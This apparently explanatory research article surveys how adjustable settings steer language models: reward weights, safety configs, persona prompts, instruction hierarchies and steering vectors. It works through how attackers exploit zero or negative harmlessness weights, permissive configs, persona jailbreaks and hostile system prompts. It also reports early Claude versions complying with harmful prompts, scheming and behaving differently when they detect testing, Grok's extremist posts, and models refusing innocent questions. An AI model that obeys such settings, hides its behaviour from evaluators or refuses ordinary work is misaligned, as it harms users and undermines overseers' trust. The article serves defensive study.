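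That check accepts the corner where harmlessness gets a weight of 0 and helpfulness gets all of it. This corner was in the training set, so an attacker can simply request it. In He and colleagues' method, the training there appears to do more than ignore harmlessness. To compute its penalty for rewards that drift too far from the weights, the method rescales each reward r:

rescaled reward = (r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

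A weight of 1 corresponds to an average reward, and a weight of 0 to a reward two standard deviations below average. When the harmlessness weight is 0, the chosen threshold makes the penalty vanish only once harmlessness has dropped more than one standard deviation below its running average. The weighted reward does not counteract the penalty, because it gives harmlessness no weight at that setting. Taken at face value, the formulas imply that a harmlessness weight of 0 works somewhat like a high toxicity score, because the model learns to be less harmless than average.

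It is harder to say how large this effect is in practice. The method adjusts the balance between the penalty and the weighted reward during training, and a separate term keeps the model near its starting point. The harmlessness results are also reward model scores, which don't directly measure how often the model complies with harmful requests.

### Training hardest where the model does worst

Even a model trained on the whole simplex may do badly in parts of it. Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO to find those parts during training. A MAESTRO prompt begins with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The model writes a reply, reward models score it, and reinforcement learning increases the weighted reward.

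Earlier methods draw the training weights from a fixed distribution, often a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates random points on the simplex and has one positive parameter α_m for each objective. When all the parameters equal 1, every point is equally likely. Larger equal values concentrate the draws near the center, and smaller ones move them toward the corners. In experiments with three fixed distributions, the one concentrated at the center did best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and worst when they were humor and helpfulness. A developer therefore cannot tell in advance which distribution to use.

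Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of the training weights lie in a difficult region, and a change to the model raises the weighted reward by one point everywhere else while lowering it by one point in that region. The average rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so ordinary training accepts the change, although the users who were already worst off lose a point. MAESTRO's goal is instead

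max over models, min over α, of the average of J_w for w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

In effect, an adversary picks the distribution of weights that is worst for the current model, and the model trains on it. The two take turns:

1. The program draws eight prompts, each with weights from the current Dirichlet distribution, and the model replies.
2. For each objective, the program replaces the raw reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, between 0 and 1, so that an objective with large numbers cannot dominate. It then combines the ranks using the weights, giving each reply a score R.
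3. If replies with an unusually large weight on objective m scored below average, α_m increases, and otherwise it decreases.
4. The model trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution.

More precisely, the third step multiplies α_m by exp(−η g_m), where η is a step size, 0.1 for two objectives, and

g_m = average of (R − average R) · (log w_m − expected log w_m)

The program also keeps each α_m between 0.001 and 100. The adversary chooses a distribution because a single worst point could shift abruptly as the model improved, and training would then help the model only at that point.

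Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. The table shows results for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. *Hypervolume* is the area of the reward plane that a method's results cover, measured from a common reference point, so higher is better. The next column gives each method's lowest weighted reward across the eleven tested weights.

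| Method | Hypervolume | Worst weighted reward | GPU hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

The two "soups" average the parameters of separately trained models, while Panacea feeds the weights into small added matrices inside the network. Training a separate model for each of the eleven weights took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or beat those models too. On humor against helpfulness, MAESTRO's worst weighted reward was 1.08, compared with 0.67 for Bone Soups. On summarization, where the two objectives hardly conflict, Bone Soups did better in the worst case.

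The adversary accounts for only part of this result. When harmlessness was traded against helpfulness on a second dataset, the best fixed distribution of weights covered the same range of trade-offs as MAESTRO, though MAESTRO did somewhat better at each point in that range. Choosing weights adversarially helped much more when humor was traded against helpfulness. The model also learned something more general than a list of weights. When researchers trained it on one pair of objectives and changed only the opening text to name the other pair, its rewards varied over a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same text.

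### Why a good weighted reward may still be unsafe

MAESTRO improves the model for the users whose preferences it serves worst, and an attacker can be one of those users. At a harmlessness weight of 0, the weighted reward is just helpfulness. If the model performs badly at this setting, the adversary shifts training toward it, and the model gets better at helping regardless of harm. The two reward models agreed on which of two BeaverTails replies ranked higher only 26% of the time, so the more helpful reply was usually the less harmless one. Better coverage of the simplex might therefore make this setting more dangerous.

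A published example uses a mild question to show the direction of the change. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also advised the user to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

The theory also has a gap at a weight of 0. Lee and colleagues prove that if one model can do as well at every weight as a model trained for that weight alone, no available policy can improve on it in one objective without doing worse in another. This result holds only when every weight is positive. When the weight on harmlessness is 0, there may be a reply that is just as helpful and less harmful, but training doesn't reward the model for being less harmful.

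A developer could require a minimum weight on harmlessness, say 0.1. This would break ties in favor of the safer reply, but it would not limit harm. With a weight of 0.1 on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness, a reply that gains one point of helpfulness and loses eight points of harmlessness still comes out ahead, by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. With a weight w on harmlessness, the model should accept a loss of up to (1 − w)/w points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained. Limiting harm would require a different training goal, such as maximizing helpfulness among replies whose harmlessness stays above a threshold.

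MAESTRO searches for the worst weights, but J_w is still the mean reward over the training questions. The arithmetic of the 10% region therefore applies to the questions as well, so a model can have a high J_w at every weight while failing badly on a rare kind of request.

The reward models also make errors. On HH-RLHF, the second dataset, MAESTRO and the methods compared with it learned to refuse innocent questions at high harmlessness weights, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave high scores to these refusals, while a different one, not used in training, penalized them. Changing reward models hurt Rewards-in-Context most. Its results collapsed, while MAESTRO remained ahead. A high score is therefore weak evidence of sensible behavior, though these errors don't make an unsafe answer likely at a high harmlessness weight.

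### Mixing models instead of prompting one

With some methods, the weights never appear in the prompt. Rewarded Soups trains one model for each objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user requests. For a helpful model and a harmless one, with w as the weight on harmlessness,

θ(w) = (1 − w) · θ_helpful + w · θ_harmless

where θ stands for all of a model's parameters. *Multi-objective decoding* leaves the models separate and mixes their predictions for each token:

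p(token) ∝ p_helpful(token)^(1−w) · p_harmless(token)^w

In both cases the setting is a number in a calculation, and the network cannot ignore it as it might ignore a number in its prompt.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, measured how much difference this makes. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and trains a small *adapter*, a matrix of changes, for each objective. The weights then decide how much of each adapter to add:

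W = W₀ + s · (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the adapters and s is a fixed scale. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weights from one corner to the other changed the average harmlessness score by 1.98 points. For a version with the weights in its prompt, the largest change was 0.38. The adapters give users much better control, which also lets a user who wants harmful replies push the model further toward them.

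Averages also hide irregular behavior on single prompts. On that model, average harmlessness never fell when its weight went up by a step. But for one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights, and 7.8 with no weight on it. A developer who tests only settings that put all the weight on one objective could therefore miss the worst setting for a given prompt. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users can lower the harmlessness weight to get more harmful replies. They recommend testing the available settings for harmful output before deployment and restricting them where necessary.

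### What happens past the end points?

The formulas for mixing models continue to give an answer when w is negative or greater than 1. Setting w to −0.5 in the first one gives

θ = θ_helpful − 0.5 · (θ_harmless − θ_helpful)

This starts from the helpful model and subtracts half of the difference between the harmless model and the helpful one. If that difference contains a tendency to refuse, the result should refuse even less than the helpful model. Large steps could also damage the parameters enough to produce gibberish, and we cannot predict from the formula which happens first.

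The effect is easier to calculate for mixtures of predictions. Suppose the next token must begin either a refusal or an answer, and that the helpful model refuses with probability 0.2 and the harmless one with probability 0.8. With w = 0.5, the mixture refuses half the time. With w = −0.5, the refusal gets a score of 0.2^1.5 / 0.8^0.5 = 0.1 and the answer gets 0.8^1.5 / 0.2^0.5 = 1.6, so the probability of refusing is 0.1/1.7, or about 6%, which is lower than for either original model. The negative weight lowers the score of whatever the harmless model makes likely, so its tendency to refuse now makes a refusal less likely.

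With LambdaMix, a negative weight subtracts an adapter. The effect is less predictable than with separately trained models, because both adapters learn from both objectives whenever their weights are above 0. Setting both weights to 0 is also invalid. It returns the original model, which would have no safety training if a developer had put all of that training into the adapters. Karouzos and Aletras evaluated weights between 0 and 1, where neither case arises.

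A negative coefficient is not always a sign of an attack. Bone Soups trains its models on mixed objectives, for instance one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another with 0.3 and 0.7, and then converts the user's weights into mixing coefficients. If the conversion solves for the coefficients that reproduce the requested weights, a user who asks for (1, 0) gets 1.75 times the first model minus 0.75 times the second:

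1.75 × (0.7, 0.3) − 0.75 × (0.3, 0.7) = (1, 0)

A valid setting thus leads to coefficients below 0 or above 1, so the developer has to check the user's weights and the resulting coefficients against different limits. Bone Soups has a separate extrapolation step, which Lee and colleagues left out of their comparison because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

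Outside language, some researchers go past the end points on purpose. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. They train one model to favor realistic driving and another to favor dangerous driving, then average their parameters. They also extrapolate beyond the two models to get more extreme cases for stress tests. This suggests that extrapolated parameters can produce usable, more dangerous behavior instead of noise. But their models predict the paths of vehicles, and a language model might break down with less extrapolation.

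## What can a system prompt, safety config or persona setting unlock?

Unlike numbers, text settings have no smallest or largest value for a program to check. Counting changed words measures little of how far a setting has moved, because replacing "forbid" with "allow" can reverse the meaning of a safety config, while someone can rewrite the whole document without changing what it permits. There is also no obvious nearest acceptable prompt for a program to substitute for a strange one. Deciding whether a text setting is out of range means judging how closely it resembles the settings the developer trained on and tested, in content, wording, length and language, and careful people may disagree.

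A hostile system prompt can also fall within the range a model was trained on. Some models give harmful answers because they were never trained on such prompts, and others because they were trained to obey them.

### Training a model to obey a safety config

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) presents CoSAlign, a method that trains a model to follow whatever safety config appears in its system prompt. The aim is for one model to serve customers with different standards. For example, a game studio may need violent dialogue, while a publisher in Arab and Islamic countries may want stories without alcohol.

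They started with about 40,000 prompts, many of them risky, and sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config permits some of the categories and forbids the rest, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, from permitting nothing to permitting everything. Ten templates turn each list into prose. The program pairs every prompt with four configs, chosen so that some permit the content the prompt asks for and others don't. GPT-4o and a copy of it with the safety training removed then write several replies, and each reply gets an error score:

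error = 0.1 × (permitted risk categories in the reply) + 3 × (forbidden risk categories in the reply) + 1 if the reply doesn't address the question

The model is trained on pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply must contain no forbidden risk and have a lower error than the rejected one. It first learns to imitate the preferred replies, and a second stage of training makes them more probable relative to the rejected ones.

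One published training example is a request for help with identity theft, under a config that permits financial crime but not privacy violations. A detailed answer contains both risks, so its error is 3.1: 0.1 for the permitted risk and 3 for the forbidden one. A refusal is preferred because its error is only 1. If the config had also permitted privacy violations, the detailed answer's error would have been 0.2, and training would have taught the model to give that answer.

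To test the result, Zhang and colleagues gave each reply a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a safety score f of 1 if it respected the config and −1 if it didn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of h × f. A refusal has h = 0, so it contributes 0 to the average. Suppose a model answers seven of ten prompts and refuses three. Six of the answers respect the config, one violates it, and all seven have h = 0.8. The model's score is (6 × 0.8 − 0.8)/10 = 0.4.

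The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Violations" are replies that were helpful but broke the config. The unseen configs involve weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers held out of training.

| Method | Score, seen configs | Violations | Score, unseen configs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, no extra training | 0.182 | 2.0% | 0.091 | 2.9% |
| The same, with five example answers | 0.217 | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
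| CoSAlign | 0.408 | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, with GPT-4o filtering the replies | 0.454 | 0% | 0.364 | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are there by construction, because the filter was the same model that judged the replies.

The configs outside CoSAlign's trained range were probably harder for any model, so its drop from 0.408 to 0.293 may not be due to the training range. The model with no extra training lost half its score on the same configs. A more serious problem is that CoSAlign broke its configs more than twice as often as that model. It still scored far higher because it answered many more questions acceptably, and the scoring lets one good answer cancel one violation. A company with a strict legal duty would not accept that trade.

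The researchers also commissioned five longer configs from safety specialists. One, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. On 200 prompts, a human annotator found that 77% of CoSAlign's replies were helpful and respected the config, while 8% were helpful but broke it. These configs resemble real business documents more than the templates do, so these results are better evidence that the method handles new wording, though none of the five configs was an attempt to misuse the model.

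### Why the model has to stay behind a reviewer

Zhang and colleagues' method requires customers to submit configs through authorized people, such as a company's own safety experts. The provider reviews each config, edits it if necessary, and returns an interface with the approved version fixed in place. The controllable model is "never directly exposed to the end users", because a malicious user could supply an unethical config.

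The condition implies that the model has no protection against its own setting. A config that permits everything makes the model unsafe by design, as a high toxicity score does in SteerLM. The ethics appendix acknowledges that people might deliberately write configs to get around ethical limits and relies on the review process to stop them, so safety depends on who may submit a config and how well reviewers check it.

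The paper's standard safety tests don't measure this risk. CoSAlign gave safe replies to 98.7% of harmful requests across four public benchmarks, about the same as the original model. But those tests used the system message "You are a helpful assistant," so they show only that the training did not make the model less safe at a harmless setting. The paper does not report the harmful compliance rate under a config written to maximize it.

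Later work has mostly tried to make models follow configs more closely. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that reads the config and gives a graded score, so training can distinguish a borderline violation from a severe one. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) has the model reason through risk categories and respond to each as its policy requires. It also describes an earlier method in which special tokens switch a model between safety modes. As with SteerLM 2.0, a model that follows configs more closely is also more useful to anyone who gets a bad config past the reviewer.

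### The Assistant as one character among many

A persona setting can affect safety without mentioning it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes one explanation, called the persona selection model. A language model learns to imitate many people, fictional characters and AIs during its main training, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The other characters remain available, and a system prompt can make the model imitate one of them instead.

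In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to discard replies that didn't play the part, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

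The largest difference among these vectors, in all three models, was between Assistant-like roles, such as reviewer and consultant, and fantastical or dramatic ones. The default Assistant was close to one extreme. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as

v = (average activation when the model acts as the Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

and used the component of an activation along v to measure how Assistant-like the model was at that moment. When they repeated the analysis on Gemma's base version, which had no post-training, the main directions were nearly identical. This fits the idea that post-training picks out a character that was already there.

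Adding the axis to the activations changed the identity the model claimed. When a system prompt cast Qwen as an economist, it normally still described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Extreme settings therefore produce a different style of speech, which is not necessarily more dangerous than what moderate settings produce.

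### Persona jailbreaks

For the safety test, Lu and colleagues used an existing collection of prompts that assign the model a character likely to go along with a harmful request, such as an extremist or a criminal. They drew 1,100 persona-question pairs covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona.

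The labels seem reliable, since a human agreed with the automatic judge on 91.6% of 200 replies. But the personas came from a collection built for jailbreaking, so the rates describe settings already selected for danger. "Harmful" also covers a broad range of replies. In one published example, the model defends the subjugation of women in the voice of an author who believes in it, which is offensive but gives an attacker no new ability.

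Steering toward the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, usually because the model redirected the request to something harmless instead of refusing. Steering away from the Assistant made them only slightly more common, and strong steering degraded the text. Even when a model has stopped acting as the Assistant, something else has to lead it to give harmful answers, as the jailbreak prompt had done.

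In another experiment that supports this point, the researchers first asked the model to play one of the 275 roles and answer an innocent question. They measured how far it had moved from the Assistant, then asked a harmful question. Ten innocent questions per role and 440 harmful questions gave 1.21 million combinations. The further the model had moved from the Assistant on the first turn, the more often it tended to give a harmful answer on the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

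Squaring those correlations shows that distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has become. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Replies near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harm, so closeness to the Assistant predicts safety better than distance predicts harm. Activation capping relies on this and holds the model near the Assistant end.

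### Drift when nobody has changed the setting

A persona can also change during a conversation without a change to the system prompt. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and gave the tested model no system prompt. The model stayed close to the Assistant persona in coding and writing tasks but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one of these conversations, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, and in another it promised exclusive companionship to someone who was cutting off all human contact.

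The user's latest message had the most influence on where the next reply fell on the axis. A statistical model given only the text of that message could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the language model had moved since its previous reply. So a user can shift the persona and shift it back by talking, without access to any setting. After several turns of ordinary explanations, Qwen refused a harmful request about half the time, although it had answered similar ones earlier in the same conversation.

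The three models were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers had turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found drift in many of them. The drift varied in strength among both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't reliably reset the persona. This seems to contradict the finding that coding keeps a model in character, but these sessions were much longer, and most of the drift was in the models' tone and self-descriptions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about harmful answers.

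Testing a persona in only one language can also leave a gap in coverage. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a vector for the Assistant persona in many languages. The projection, which measures how strongly the persona is present, was 47.0 for languages with plentiful training text, 37.0 for a middle group and 20.3 for those with little. These figures describe activations, not behavior, but they give a developer who has tested a persona only in English reason to test it in other languages.

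### Ordinary personality descriptions

Many products give a chatbot a personality for innocent reasons, unlike attackers, who choose extreme characters. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personality descriptions of about 50 words each, none of them a jailbreak prompt. The descriptions used five standard traits from psychology, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. Most varied one or two traits, and a few described manipulative or callous characters. The researchers put each description in the system prompt and asked roughly 380 harmful questions in eight areas, including medicine, violence and privacy. In a second version, they added five harmless sample dialogues showing the personality.

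| Model | Harmful compliance with description only | With sample dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% |

These are averages over all the personas. Llama's rate was 3.3% with no persona and 3.8% with a highly conscientious and agreeable one, but a persona that changed only one trait raised it to 41.4%. Two older reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, still had rates of 15% to 18%.

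The sample dialogues cut Gemma's rate by a factor of eleven but hardly changed Qwen's. So a developer who approves a personality description can't assume the approval still holds when someone adds harmless text around it.

The personas ranked similarly by danger on every model, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. An attacker can therefore look for a dangerous persona on a model they run themselves and try it on another, and a reviewer can learn which kinds of description to worry about. The same ranking does not hold when a steering vector sets the personality instead of a prompt.

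### What an instruction hierarchy does with a hostile system prompt

Developers' main defense against users who try to override a setting is the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of who may tell the model what. In OpenAI's version, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the model's provider, the developer message from the company that built the application, and tool messages from sources such as web searches. (With many other models, "system prompt" covers both of the first two.)

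The rule works by elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and C_i the set of replies that satisfy the i-th source, from highest rank to lowest. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if the two sets have a reply in common, and otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request. The model follows an instruction to answer in French because it doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

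If the highest-ranking message tells the model to help with anything and never refuse, B₁ contains only replies that comply. When a user asks for something harmful, the harmful answer is in B₁, so the rule permits it. If a user asks the model to refuse dangerous requests, the model discards that instruction because it conflicts with the higher-ranking one. The rule doesn't distinguish good top-level instructions from bad ones, so any refusal has to come from other training, which must be strong enough to outweigh the model's training to follow the system prompt.

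Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions, using a second model to write attacks. Training raised its average score on 16 tests of this instruction hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. The attacking model could write only the lower-ranking message, so the training didn't include hostile higher-ranking instructions.

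The training also made the model better at resisting users but not developers. The model followed the developer over the user in 95% of conflicts, up from 83%, and the system message over the user in 95%, up from 84%. When the developer conflicted with the system message, which carries the provider's rules, the model followed the system message 86% of the time both before and after training. A hostile developer therefore still overrode the provider in about one conflict in seven.

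*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes adding a level above the developer's system prompt. Its five levels, from highest to lowest priority, are platform governance, the system prompt, the user's configuration, the user's messages and tool outputs. This would let platform rules override a hostile developer's instructions, as long as the attacker can't write at the top level. With five levels, the model must learn ten pairwise priorities, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing models learn fewer than five levels and may not generalize to more.

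Models often fail to respect even a two-level hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can give too much weight internally to the user's request. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that grade other models' replies. On examples where system and user prompts often conflicted, most graders did significantly worse than random guessing because they preferred the reply that obeyed the user. Training a model with such a grader would reward it for obeying the user over the system prompt.

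Zhang and colleagues see the hierarchy as a complement to safety configs, since it makes it harder for a user to insert a new config through a message. It can't protect against a bad config that arrives through the official channel.

### The missing dataset

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes the clearest case of a gap in coverage. Early versions of the model often followed harmful system prompts, even in extreme cases. In simulations, they tried to buy drugs and stolen identities, and gave advice on making explosives. When a system prompt told them they were powering a medical app that sold sham products, they complied almost every time.

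While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The model's usual aversion to harmful requests had not carried over to a kind of setting missing from its training. Anthropic didn't think the missing data was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the training. Outside testers had found so much scheming and deception in an early version that they advised against releasing it. Their tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal no matter what, and Anthropic attributed most of the scheming and deception to the same deference to system prompts.

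The released model rarely complied, and when it did, someone had usually also written the beginnings of its replies, often on every turn. So training on the missing kind of setting was part of a remedy that worked. With CoSAlign, more training on permissive configs would have the opposite effect, because the preferred reply to a harmful request under those configs can be the harmful answer.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which complicates testing for this problem. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts. Real rates of cooperation may therefore be somewhat higher than measured ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had its best results so far on the company's automated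 behavioral audit, but that overall result doesn't measure how often a hostile system prompt succeeds.

### Grok's system prompts

The best-documented incidents outside a laboratory involve Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, an xAI engineer instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, of spreading misinformation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In May, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. xAI published the prompt, added controls on which employees could edit it, and promised constant monitoring.

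Those controls were aimed at unauthorized edits, but in July a software update caused a worse incident, in which Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said that an outdated instruction had accidentally ended up in the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

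Musk had first blamed users' prompts. That is compatible with xAI's explanation that the system prompt told Grok to mirror other people's posts, since such an instruction does harm only when some of the posts are vile. Nobody testing that system prompt with polite questions would have seen the problem. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* notes that some of the remarks appeared in threads without any clear provocation. xAI also has an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model.

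Problems continued after xAI edited the prompt, and Willison (2025) describes another fix about a week later. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 would search the internet and sometimes find the "MechaHitler" meme that its earlier posts had made famous. When asked for its opinion, it would look up what Musk had said. xAI added another line to the system prompt, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

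## What happens as a steering vector is applied more strongly?

An experimenter can raise a steering vector's strength, α, in small steps and watch how the model's behavior changes. Weak steering usually changes almost nothing, stronger steering produces the intended behavior, and very strong steering produces incoherent text. Experiments show that refusals fail before the text becomes incoherent, when the model can still explain how to do something dangerous.

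### Strength relative to what?

The same α can have very different effects in different places. Activations vary in length with depth and between model families, so one fixed α may be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore often use a relative strength,

c = (length of αv) / (typical length of h)

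Korznikov and colleagues test eight values of c from 0.25 to 2. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports the same kind of ratio.

The ratio c is a natural choice because it determines how far a random vector turns the activation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so h and αv form the two short sides of a right triangle. Adding them turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is c, or about 14 degrees at c = 0.25, 45 degrees at c = 1 and 63 degrees at c = 2. Later layers rescale each activation to a standard length before they process it, so the change in direction matters more than the change in length. At c = 1, the random vector contributes as much to the input of those layers as the text does.

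Equal values of c still don't guarantee equal effects. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), researchers steered several models toward refusal to protect them from a jailbreak. On Llama 3.1, steering the output of a layer helped over a narrow range of c, above which the text broke down. On RWKV-6, which has no attention, even c = 4 left the harmful compliance rate at 47.5%, the same as without steering. Much smaller values worked on RWKV-6 when the researchers instead steered components inside the layer.

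### From no effect to gibberish

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out the effect of α in a simplified language model, with a vector made by subtracting averages. They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly and that each concept has its own set of tokens. For each token z, let

M(z) = (average log p(z) over texts with the concept) − (average log p(z) over texts without it)

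Tokens typical of the concept have a positive M. It follows from the assumptions that steering multiplies the probability of each token by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

Suppose three tokens could come next. Token A is more common in texts without the concept and has M = −2. Token B is equally common in both sets of texts, so its M is 0. Token C belongs to the concept and has M = 1.

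| Strength α | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

Token C becomes steadily more likely as α increases, as intended. Token B is unrelated to the concept, yet it is the most likely of the three at α = 2, because steering has already suppressed A, but C has not yet overtaken B. If A began a refusal and B began an answer, a vector meant to promote C would make an answer the most likely response at this strength.

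Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, almost every token's probability rises and then falls, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it. A side effect can therefore be larger at a weak setting than at the one the developer chose.

The theory also explains why moderate steering looks cheap. It measures quality by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next in the training text, which goes up as predictions get worse. For small α,

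increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ V α²

where V is the variance of M among the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. The token probabilities themselves change in proportion to α. Reducing the strength from 0.2 to 0.1 thus halves the change in behavior but cuts the loss of quality to a quarter, so at low strengths behavior changes noticeably before quality does.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows without limit, a real transformer's output approaches a fixed distribution that depends on the vector but not on the prompt. They tested their predictions on eleven models, and the results broadly matched the expected curves. At α = 200, a vector for "evil" put words such as "horrifying" and "destruction" among the most likely next tokens. At strengths high enough that the prompt no longer affects the output, the model can't answer a harmful question.

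Studies that grade whole replies find a similar pattern. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that most personality traits became more pronounced at low steering strengths and then faded as strength increased, while coherence and relevance fell toward zero. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) reports that with random vectors, coherence stays flat at first and then declines gradually. Less coherent replies also tend to be less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent replies from two steered Llama models were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent.

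### The usable range

Developers who use steering look for strengths that change behavior without damaging the model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early search for this "sweet spot". Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20 on their own scale. They checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range.

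Even inside this range, features had effects that their names did not suggest and that a developer checking only MMLU would have missed. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted the model's answers about immigration by about 22 points, while a feature about immigration shifted them by about 4.

Raj turned the search for a usable range into a formal procedure and tested it on four models with seven to eight billion parameters. For each of seven behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal, the procedure first picks a layer. It then searches for the strength that changes the behavior most without lowering accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than a fixed amount, and tests that setting, unchanged, on new questions.

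The changes in behavior carried over well to the new questions, but the settings often no longer stayed within the capability limits. With a budget of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the budget. The figure rose to 72.7% with a budget of three points and 76.8% with five. Some of the failures at one point may be due to chance, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval had to stay within the budget on every benchmark. Still, a developer who tunes α on one set of questions should expect somewhat worse results on others. Raj also found that settings that passed all three benchmarks could damage abilities the benchmarks don't cover.

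### Random vectors and refusals

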